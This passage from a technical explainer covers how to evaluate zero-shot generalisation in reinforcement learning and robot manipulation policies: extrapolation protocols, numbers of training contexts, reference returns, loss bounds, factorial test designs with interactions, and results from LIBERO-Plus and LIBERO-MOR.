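3. extrapolation in an ordered factor;
4. an entirely new value of an unordered factor.

This expectation is reasonable but not guaranteed to hold. Generalising to gravity far outside the training range could easily be harder than handling a new object that behaves like a familiar one.

Whether a factor is ordered does not depend on whether it changes the dynamics or the rewards. Target speed changes the reward function and is a number, while control direction changes the dynamics and is either normal or reversed, with no values between or beyond them. Some tasks in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks* combine reversed controls with a varying arm length. If training includes both control directions, these tasks can test extrapolation only in arm length.

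*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) suggests ways to measure how far a test is from training when the difference has no natural scale. For images or text, it suggests comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns so that similar items get similar numbers. For movements, it suggests dynamic time warping, which compares two sequences after allowing for differences in speed.

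Such a distance depends on which features of the goals it compares. A text embedding might place "open the drawer" and "close the drawer" near each other, while a comparison of the movements might not. The paper describes its grouping of changes as partly subjective. If researchers publish the full lists of training and test goals, readers can judge for themselves how novel the test goals are.

### Default, random and extreme contexts

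Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out a simple protocol for numerical factors. They made three versions of each of six simulated control tasks. In the default version (D), every physical parameter keeps its usual value. In the random version (R), each episode draws every parameter from a range around that value. In the extreme version (E), each episode draws every parameter from just below or just above the random range. These are the values for HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot:

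| Parameter | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.90 | 0.70–1.10 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.10–1.30 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

Training on each version and testing on each version gives nine pairs, which Packer and colleagues reduced to three scores. "Default" is the success rate after training and testing on D, and "Interpolation" is the same for R. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of the success rates for training on D and testing on R, training on D and testing on E, and training on R and testing on E. If these rates were 80%, 20% and 50%, Extrapolation would be the cube root of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%. If any of the three rates is zero, Extrapolation is also zero.

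The performance measure was success, such as walking 20 metres, because returns were not comparable between contexts. Moving a heavier torso takes more energy, which changes the reward, but 20 metres is the same distance for every robot.

A2C and PPO are standard algorithms. EPOpt concentrates training on the episodes with the lowest rewards, and RL² gives the agent a memory. Each agent trained for 15,000 episodes. The table shows success rates averaged over the six tasks and five runs, with the better-performing network for PPO and EPOpt and the simpler one for A2C.

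| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8% | 46.3% | 33.5% |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the standard algorithms generalised better overall than the specialised ones. EPOpt improved on PPO in only three of the six tasks, and it mostly failed to learn when they combined it with A2C. RL² was difficult to train, even though it could practise in each test context for one episode before the episode that counted. This advantage meant that its test was not zero-shot.

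The size of the drop from one version to the next is less informative than the comparison between algorithms. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E, so some of the drop was by design. The drop also varied greatly between tasks. PPO's three scores on Hopper, a one-legged robot, were 85.5%, 39.7% and 10.4%, whereas A2C scored 100% for interpolation and 93.6% for extrapolation on CartPole.

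The extreme version also leaves out many possible contexts. Each parameter can be below, inside or above its random range, which gives 27 combinations for three parameters. The random version covers the one combination with every parameter inside its range, and the extreme version covers the eight with every parameter outside. Neither covers the other 18, which have only one or two parameters outside their ranges. A robot that fails in the extreme version might cope well with a heavy torso if its power and friction were normal.

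The "Extrapolation" score also combines results from agents with different training. Two of its three parts come from an agent trained only on the default values, and the third comes from an agent trained on a range. Reporting the three parts separately shows whether the wider training helped.

### How many contexts?

The number of training contexts is worth testing in any environment. Kirk and colleagues propose measuring context efficiency, the number of training contexts an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. This matters because a new context may be much harder to obtain than another episode in an old one, for example if it requires another robot or patient.

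Collecting more episodes cannot fully replace adding more training contexts. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses agents that learn from recorded data and gives an upper bound on how far they fall short of the best policy. One part of the bound depends on the number of training environments, and the other on how well the recordings cover the best policy's behaviour. Recording more episodes in the same environments can improve coverage but leaves the first part unchanged.

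To measure the effect of the number of training contexts alone, the designer has to keep their range fixed. Going from 20 friction values between 0.5 and 1 to 100 values between 0.2 and 1.5 changes both the number and the range, so a better test score could be due to either. The number of factors that vary also matters. With five values per factor, two factors give 25 combinations and five factors give 3,125, so 100 contexts are enough to cover every combination of two factors but would miss most combinations of five.

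Prior knowledge can reduce the number of training contexts needed. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* uses a single training context, but relies on knowing how the physics changes near that context. Kirk and colleagues point out that without any such assumption, one can always construct a family of environments in which the training contexts give no information about the test contexts.

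The number of test contexts affects how precise the result is. Suppose a policy always succeeds in 70% of contexts and always fails in the rest. With 20 randomly chosen test contexts, its measured success rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 points with 1,000. Running each of the 20 contexts a hundred times would not reduce this error, because it comes from which contexts are in the sample. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks* uses 20 contexts per test set and ten episodes in each, so small differences on any one of its tasks deserve caution.

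### What existing environments vary

Designers often start from an existing environment, which limits what they can test. Kirk and colleagues counted 55 environments, and the table shows the share that varied each component.

| Component | Environments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | 42 | 76% |
| Observations | 29 | 53% |
| Rewards | 20 | 36% |
| Dynamics | 19 | 35% |

The figures add up to 110, so an environment varied two components on average. Ten environments varied only the observations, and nine varied only the initial states. Only CausalWorld, which simulates a robot handling objects, made it easy to test all four components.

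The exact numbers are uncertain. Kirk and colleagues write that RWRL, a set of control tasks modelled on real-world difficulties, is the only environment that varies the dynamics alone, but their table appears to list rewards and initial states for it as well. They also count 20 environments with one kind of variation and 34 with several, which adds up to 54, not 55. Some entries depend on how one defines the state. For example, Packer and colleagues say they change the dynamics, while the table also lists initial states for their work. These discrepancies don't affect the main pattern, which is that initial states varied about twice as often as rewards or dynamics.

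Work published since the survey first appeared in 2021 fills some of its gaps. The Actuator Inversion Benchmark (2026) and the tests Röder and colleagues published in 2025 change only the dynamics. KAGE-Bench (2026) changes only what the agent sees. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* calls tests that change only the reward function "task generalisation" and tests that change only the dynamics "dynamics generalisation". *Before We Adapt* (2026) makes controlled changes to the physics and to the form of the observations to find out which of them limits the reuse of a learned world model.

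Tests that isolate the dynamics or the reward are therefore no longer rare. But it would take a new count, not individual examples, to show whether initial states and observations are still the components varied most often. A count by component also gives little information about the range of changes within each one. For example, CARL's changes to the dynamics are mostly gradual, so a designer who wanted to test reversed or swapped controls needed a different benchmark.

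## Finding out which component caused a drop in return

An agent's return may fall in new contexts because they are harder, because their rewards are on a different scale, because the agent lacks information, or because it makes new mistakes. Several components may also have changed at once. To separate these causes, a designer needs reference scores and a plan for which components to change together.

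### Why the gap alone can mislead

Harder contexts or a different reward scale can change the generalisation gap even when the agent makes no mistakes, as happened with the slippery corridor and the doubled reward.

The gap also favours agents that learned little, because their return has less room to fall. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven robot policies on the simulated LIBERO tasks, with and without disturbances such as blurred images and delayed commands. With disturbances, UniVLA's success rate fell from 79.0% to 39.7%, and AVA-VLA's from 95.0% to 49.7%. UniVLA has the smaller gap, 39.3 points against 45.3, but it succeeded less often in both conditions. Comparing ratios reverses the order, since UniVLA kept 50.2% of its original success rate and AVA-VLA kept 52.3%.

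Kirk and colleagues still consider the gap useful because benchmarks are often very unlike the eventual application. An algorithm with a lower test return but a much smaller gap may be the safer choice for a new setting. They recommend judging algorithms mainly by their test return in a specific kind of problem, and using the gap to break ties or when predictable performance matters most. A smaller gap is not an improvement by itself, because a method can shrink it just by lowering the training return.

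### Two reference returns

One useful reference is the return of an agent trained on the test contexts, with the same algorithm, inputs and amount of training as the agent under test. Call it J_ref. It splits the gap into two parts:

J_train − J_test = (J_train − J_ref) + (J_ref − J_test).

The first part measures how much harder the test contexts are for this algorithm. The second measures what the agent lost by training elsewhere.

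The other reference, J_best, is the best return that any policy could get in the test contexts with the same information. These invented numbers show how the two work together:

| Quantity | Return |
|---|---|
| Agent in its training contexts | 8.0 |
| Agent in the test contexts | 5.0 |
| Agent trained on the test contexts | 6.5 |
| Best possible in the test contexts with the same information | 7.2 |

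The gap in return is 3.0, but 1.5 of it is due to harder contexts. Better generalisation could recover the other 1.5, and a better learning algorithm might add as much as 0.7 more.

If the reference agent trains on the levels used in the test, it may memorise them, so it is often better to train it on other levels from the same distribution. It should also train on as many contexts as the original agent did. The reference agent can score lower than the original agent, for instance if rewards in the test contexts are too rare to learn from and the original training contexts provided an easier start.

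J_best can be calculated only in small problems. In the corridor whose controls may be reversed, it is 0.8145 for an agent that has to discover the controls and 0.9 for one that knows them. In larger problems, the highest return of any known agent can be used instead, but a better agent may later exceed that return.

These references also help with differences in scale. One can report

(J_test − J_random) / (J_best − J_random),

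where J_random is the return of a policy that acts at random. Dividing J_test by J_best is not always enough. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to every return when γ is 0.9. An agent with 5 out of 10 would then have 15 out of 20, and its ratio would rise from 50% to 75% without any change in behaviour. Subtracting J_random removes the added 10.

### How much a small change can cost

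Mathematical bounds give the largest loss in return that a change of a given size in each component could cause. Suppose the policy is fixed and has no memory, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The return from any state then lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

The size of a change in probabilities is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. If a coin's chance of heads rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the distance is 0.05. For rewards, the size is the largest change in reward for any state and action. Each example below uses a change of 0.05.

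**Initial states.** The expected return is an average of the returns from the starting states, so moving a share ε of the probability from the best state to the worst lowers it by at most ε × 10 = 0.5.

Each reward falls by at most ε, so the return falls by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ) = 0.5.

**Dynamics.** Let D be the largest difference, over all states, between the policy's returns under the old and new dynamics. In one step, the changed probabilities can cost up to γ × ε/(1 − γ). The difference from the next state onwards is at most D, discounted by γ. Therefore

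D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD, which gives D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)² = 4.5.

This result is a form of the simulation lemma, which relates errors in a model of the dynamics to errors in the predicted return.

**Observations.** As Cherepanov and colleagues proved, changing the observations of a memoryless policy is equivalent to changing the policy. Let π be the old state policy, π′ the new one, and δ the largest total variation distance between their action probabilities in any state. The performance-difference lemma gives the loss as

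J(π) − J(π′) = the expected sum, over the steps t of an episode under π′, of γᵗ × Σₐ [π(a|sₜ) − π′(a|sₜ)] × Q(sₜ,a),

where Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π. Since Q lies between 0 and 10, the inner sum is at most δ × 10 = 0.5. The discount factors add up to 10, so the loss is at most δ/(1 − γ)² = 5.

| Component | Largest loss according to the bound | Loss for a change of 0.05, out of 10 |
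|---|---|---|
| Initial states | ε/(1 − γ) | 0.5 |
| Rewards | ε/(1 − γ) | 0.5 |
| Dynamics | γε/(1 − γ)² | 4.5 |
| Observations | δ/(1 − γ)² | 5 |

The last two bounds are much larger because an error can occur at every step and reduce all later rewards. The bound for observations is slightly larger than the one for dynamics because a wrong action can also lose the current reward, whereas a wrong transition affects only later rewards.

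### Why the bounds do not predict actual losses

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until new dynamics give it a 5% chance per step of falling into a pit, where it earns nothing. If the robot can never get out, its return drops from 10 to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9. This loss of 3.1 is the most that a change of this size can cause. The bound of 4.5 is higher because it includes the risk of a first fall at every step, even after the robot has fallen. If the robot always climbs out after one step, the same change lowers its return by less than 0.5.

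The drop in return also depends on where the change occurs. New dynamics in a room the agent never enters do not lower its return, but the bound is calculated as if every state were affected as badly as the worst one. The bound is also useless for many physical changes. If a slightly heavier box always ends up one millimetre short of its old position, no outcome is the same as before and the total variation distance is 1. The bound is then 90, although no policy's return can fall by more than 10.

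The table also doesn't rank the components by difficulty, because a 0.05 change in rewards and a 0.05 change in transition probabilities have no common unit. δ measures how much the policy's response changes, not how much the picture changes. Painting the walls blue gives a δ of 0 for a policy that ignores colour and may give a δ of 1 for one that relies on it. For a policy with memory, the observation bound would have to cover changes in its response to whole histories. The bounds show where small errors could accumulate, but measuring the actual loss in return requires a test.

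### Changing components alone and together

The simplest design has five conditions, a baseline and one for each changed component. For a delivery robot, the changes might be a new starting room, a wet floor, a new destination and dim lighting. Everything else should stay the same, including the set of tasks and the random seeds. The robot should be told the new destination. Otherwise, the reward condition would mostly measure the effect of not knowing it.

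This design cannot reveal interactions, which occur when the effect of one change depends on another. The following returns are invented:

| | Bright light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Wet floor | 8.0 | 4.0 |

The wet floor alone lowers the return by 1.0 and the dim light alone lowers it by 0.5, so adding the losses predicts a return of 7.5 with both. The actual return is 4.0 because the robot normally slows down when it sees a wet patch, and it cannot see the patch in the dark. The interaction is 4.0 − 8.0 − 8.5 + 9.0 = −3.5. Testing one change at a time omits the bottom-right condition, so the robot would look safe in buildings that are both wet and dark.

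Both changes together lower the return by 5.0, and this drop can't be divided uniquely between the dynamics and the observations. Adding the wet floor lowers the return by 1.0 in bright light but by 4.5 in dim light. Averaging these figures assigns 2.75 to the dynamics and leaves 2.25 for the observations, but the averages don't show that most of the drop occurs only when both changes are present.

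Part of an interaction may be unavoidable. Suppose the best policy with the same information as the agent would score 9.5 on the dry floor in either light, 8.5 on the wet floor in bright light, and 6.5 on the wet floor in dim light. That policy's interaction is 6.5 − 8.5 − 9.5 + 9.5 = −2.0, and only the remaining −1.5 is due to the agent, so replacing the robot's camera might help more than training the agent longer.

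Testing every combination of the original and changed forms of the four components takes 2⁴ = 16 conditions, which is enough to find interactions among two, three or four components. If 16 is too many, every two-way interaction can be found with 11 conditions, made up of the baseline, the four single changes and the six pairs of changes. With three versions of each component, the full design takes 3⁴ = 81 conditions.

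For a fixed number of episodes, the full design can estimate each component's average effect from more episodes than the five-condition design. With 160 episodes, the five-condition design has 32 per condition, so each effect compares 32 episodes with 32. The full design has only ten per condition, but each change is present in half of its episodes, so each average effect compares 80 with 80. That average covers all combinations of the other changes, so the single-change results still need to be reported separately.

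### Uncertainty over contexts and training runs

Two agents trained with the same algorithm can behave differently because their random starting weights and experience differ. A result from one trained agent therefore describes that agent, not the algorithm. If R training runs are tested in the same C contexts, the standard error of the average return is roughly

√(σ_run²/R + σ_context²/C),

where σ_run and σ_context are the standard deviations between runs and between contexts. This leaves out the randomness of single episodes and the chance that different runs fail in different contexts. For example, with σ_run = 1 and σ_context = 2, five runs and 100 contexts give a standard error of 0.49. Using 1,000 contexts only reduces it to 0.45, whereas 20 runs with the original 100 contexts reduce it to 0.30.

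Interactions are harder to measure than single drops because an interaction is calculated from four averages and a drop from only two. If each average has an independent standard error of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.7 for a drop and 1.0 for an interaction. The invented interaction of −3.5 would be clearly distinguishable from zero, but one of −1 would not.

Testing the same agents in matched contexts reduces this uncertainty, because a context that is hard for other reasons affects both sides of a comparison. The designer can calculate the drop or interaction for each training run and report how much it varies between runs.

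*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) pairs its tests in this way, running each robot policy once on the same 1,506 tasks. With the Ovis-U1 model and a changed camera position, the paper's method succeeded on 71 tasks where the baseline failed, and the baseline succeeded on nine where the method failed, a clear difference. With another model, Wan, the counts were 31 and 28, which chance could easily explain.

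### Robot policies with one factor changed

Some recent robot tests come close to the one-at-a-time design. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies in LIBERO, where a simulated arm carries out instructions such as "put the bowl on the plate", and changed seven factors separately. The table assigns each factor to a component, treating the positions of the arm and objects as the underlying state and the images and instruction as observations. Its averages are calculated from the paper's results for individual policies.

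| Factor changed | Component | Average success | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.6% | 76.5–97.6% |
| Background textures | Observations | 67.5% | 14.5–92.5% |
| Wording of the instruction | Observations | 65.3% | 26.8–83.6% |
| Lighting | Observations | 61.0% | 4.4–91.6% |
| Object layout | Initial states | 60.9% | 31.6–77.1% |
| Image noise | Observations | 50.8% | 12.2–79.4% |
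| Arm's starting pose | Initial states | 30.5% | 4.1–50.3% |
| Camera viewpoint | Observations | 28.5% | 0.3–66.4% |

The two hardest factors belong to different components, and the five observation factors differ greatly in difficulty, so blaming a failure on "the observations" would be too vague. The averages give extra weight to one design, since four of the ten policies are versions of OpenVLA-OFT or build on it.

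The policies' inputs explain some of the differences. With the external camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time, but a version without the wrist camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the external camera's image, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. When they blacked out both cameras' images, success was close to zero.

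A policy can also show only a small drop under new wording because it ignores its instructions, as some did in the LIBERO tests described earlier. Fei and colleagues changed the target in both the instruction and the success condition, which changed the reward function and told the policy about the change. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm usually carried out the original task.

Testing factors separately also shows what a remedy improves. Fei and colleagues trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied objects, backgrounds, lighting, camera angles, wording and image noise, but no new starting poses. The last column gives the results of *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), whose policy describes movements relative to what it observes instead of a fixed set of axes.

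| Factor changed | Before further training | After further training | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% | 69.7% |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 66.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| Background textures | 91.0% | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | 84.0% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 82.1% |

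Training on varied views almost solved the camera test, although the training angles were only 5 degrees from the tested ones. It helped little with new starting poses. The newer policy did much better on starting poses and worse on camera views. Two policies with similar totals could therefore need different fixes.

The total is also a poor measure of how much the changes lower the success rate. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% success on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus for the same policy, but cautions that the categories differ in difficulty and composition. Fei and colleagues removed candidate tasks that all or most of their policies could solve, so the LIBERO-Plus tasks are not a random sample of the possible changes.

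### Adding changes to the dynamics

None of the seven LIBERO-Plus factors changes friction, mass or the effect of a command. LIBERO-MOR includes such changes among its 22 factors, each of which has three strengths. Chen and colleagues ran every policy on 40 tasks with five seeds at each strength of each factor, for a total of 13,200 disturbed episodes per policy. They matched each disturbed episode to an undisturbed one with the same task and seed.

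They group the factors by where the disturbance enters the control system. The next table regroups them by component and gives the average share of the undisturbed success rate that the seven policies kept.

| Component | Factors | Success kept |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 10 for images, 4 for instructions, 3 for readings of the robot's own position | 55% |
| Dynamics | Noisy, delayed or dropped commands; objects' mass and friction | 63% |
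| Initial states | Extra objects in the scene | 78% |
| Reward function | None | – |

The ranking depends heavily on the chosen factors. Initial states look easy here because the only change is to add objects, but a new starting pose was one of the hardest changes in LIBERO-Plus. Within the dynamics, the policies kept about 70% of their success when mass and friction changed, but 48% when commands arrived late. A delay also means that the state must include pending commands, because the next position depends on them.

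The strength of each change also matters. At the strongest setting, the simulator multiplied mass and friction by factors between 0.5 and 2 and delayed commands by five steps. Nobody has shown that these changes are equally large. All seven policies got worse as the delay grew, and at five steps they kept between 15.7% and 44.5% of their success. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 60.5% to 28.6% and then to 2.2% as motion blur increased, while another policy, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68%.

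If the loss does not grow with the strength of the disturbance, an extra control is worth running, with the disturbance software on but its strength at zero. If success still falls, part of the loss comes from the test procedure.

The five seeds in Chen and colleagues' benchmark vary only the test episodes. Like LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark tests particular released policies, so it cannot show how much the results would differ if the same method were trained again.

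### Matching a robot taxonomy to the components

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* lists 22 kinds of change and groups them by their effect on the policy's inputs and required actions. A change is visual if the first image differs, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. A change can belong to more than one group. The table applies the two classifications to the task "put carrot on plate".

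| Change | Group in the taxonomy | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Move the camera | Visual | Observations |
| Reword the instruction but keep the goal | Semantic | Observations |
| Change the carrot's mass so that it needs a different grip | Behavioural | Dynamics |
| Move the carrot | Visual and behavioural | Initial states |
| Fit a different gripper | Visual and behavioural | Dynamics, and observations if the camera sees it |
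| Ask for the carrot in the sink | Semantic and behavioural | Reward function, and the instruction in the observations |

Each classification gives information that the other lacks. Moving the carrot and fitting a new gripper fall into the same taxonomy group but affect different components. The taxonomy shows whether the correct actions change, which can't be determined from the component alone.

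In its first real-robot study, the paper tested three policies on four tasks and 55 variations of them, with five trials per policy on each task and variation, for 885 trials in total. None of the variations was a hidden change in mass or friction. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured from five trials has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Results for single variations are therefore imprecise, so the paper grouped the variations into broader kinds.

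Across the policies, the average correlation between performance on different visual changes was 0.84, compared with 0.02 for changes from different groups. Success with one visual change may therefore help predict success with another. But the average correlation among semantic changes was −0.07, so they do not seem to measure a single ability. These correlations are rough because the main comparison included only three policies.

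### Combined changes in robot tests

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with every pair of the six factors other than wording, running 2,000 trials per condition. They checked whether the effects multiply, so that if one change leaves 80% of the original success rate and another leaves 50%, the two together leave 40%. All 15 pairs did worse than this rule predicts. The difference was statistically significant for 12 of them at the usual 5% level, and for five after a strict correction for making 15 comparisons.

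The conclusion partly depends on whether the losses are multiplied or added. The table compares the results with the predictions from both methods, calculated using the policy's original success rate of 97.1%.

| Factors changed together | Measured | Predicted by multiplying | Predicted by adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and background | 37.7% | 50.6% | 46.0% |
| Camera and image noise | 36.7% | 42.2% | 31.7% |
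| Camera and starting pose | 19.1% | 23.1% | −0.7% |

Camera and background changes together lowered the success rate more than either the additive or the multiplicative rule predicts, even though both affect only the observations. Camera and noise changes together lowered it more than the multiplicative rule predicts but less than the additive rule predicts, so anyone reporting an interaction should name the rule and give the success rates used. In eight of the 15 pairs, the measured success rate was above the additive prediction. For large losses, the additive rule can predict a negative success rate, as in the last row.

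Six of the 15 pairs combine two observation factors, one combines two initial-state factors, and eight combine one of each. None changes the dynamics or reward function, so the experiment could not detect a problem like the invented one with the wet floor and dim light.

Testing combinations on a real robot takes much longer. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied an object's position on an 11 by 11 grid and used three table heights and three camera viewpoints. This allows up to 1,089 combinations, though not all were valid. The team ran 2,331 trials over three tasks to get a nearly complete record for comparison.

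Their method chooses the trials one at a time:

1. Run a few randomly chosen combinations and score each one.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score, and its own uncertainty, for every other combination.
3. Run the combination expected to provide the most information.
4. Update the model and repeat until the trials run out.

Liao and colleagues report that, with a budget of 100 trials, this typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with choosing at random. The model can predict scores for untested combinations, but a failure confined to a few of them may go unnoticed if nearby combinations work well. The designer can reserve some trials for combinations where there is a known reason to expect an interaction, such as a low table and a camera whose view doesn't include the tabletop.
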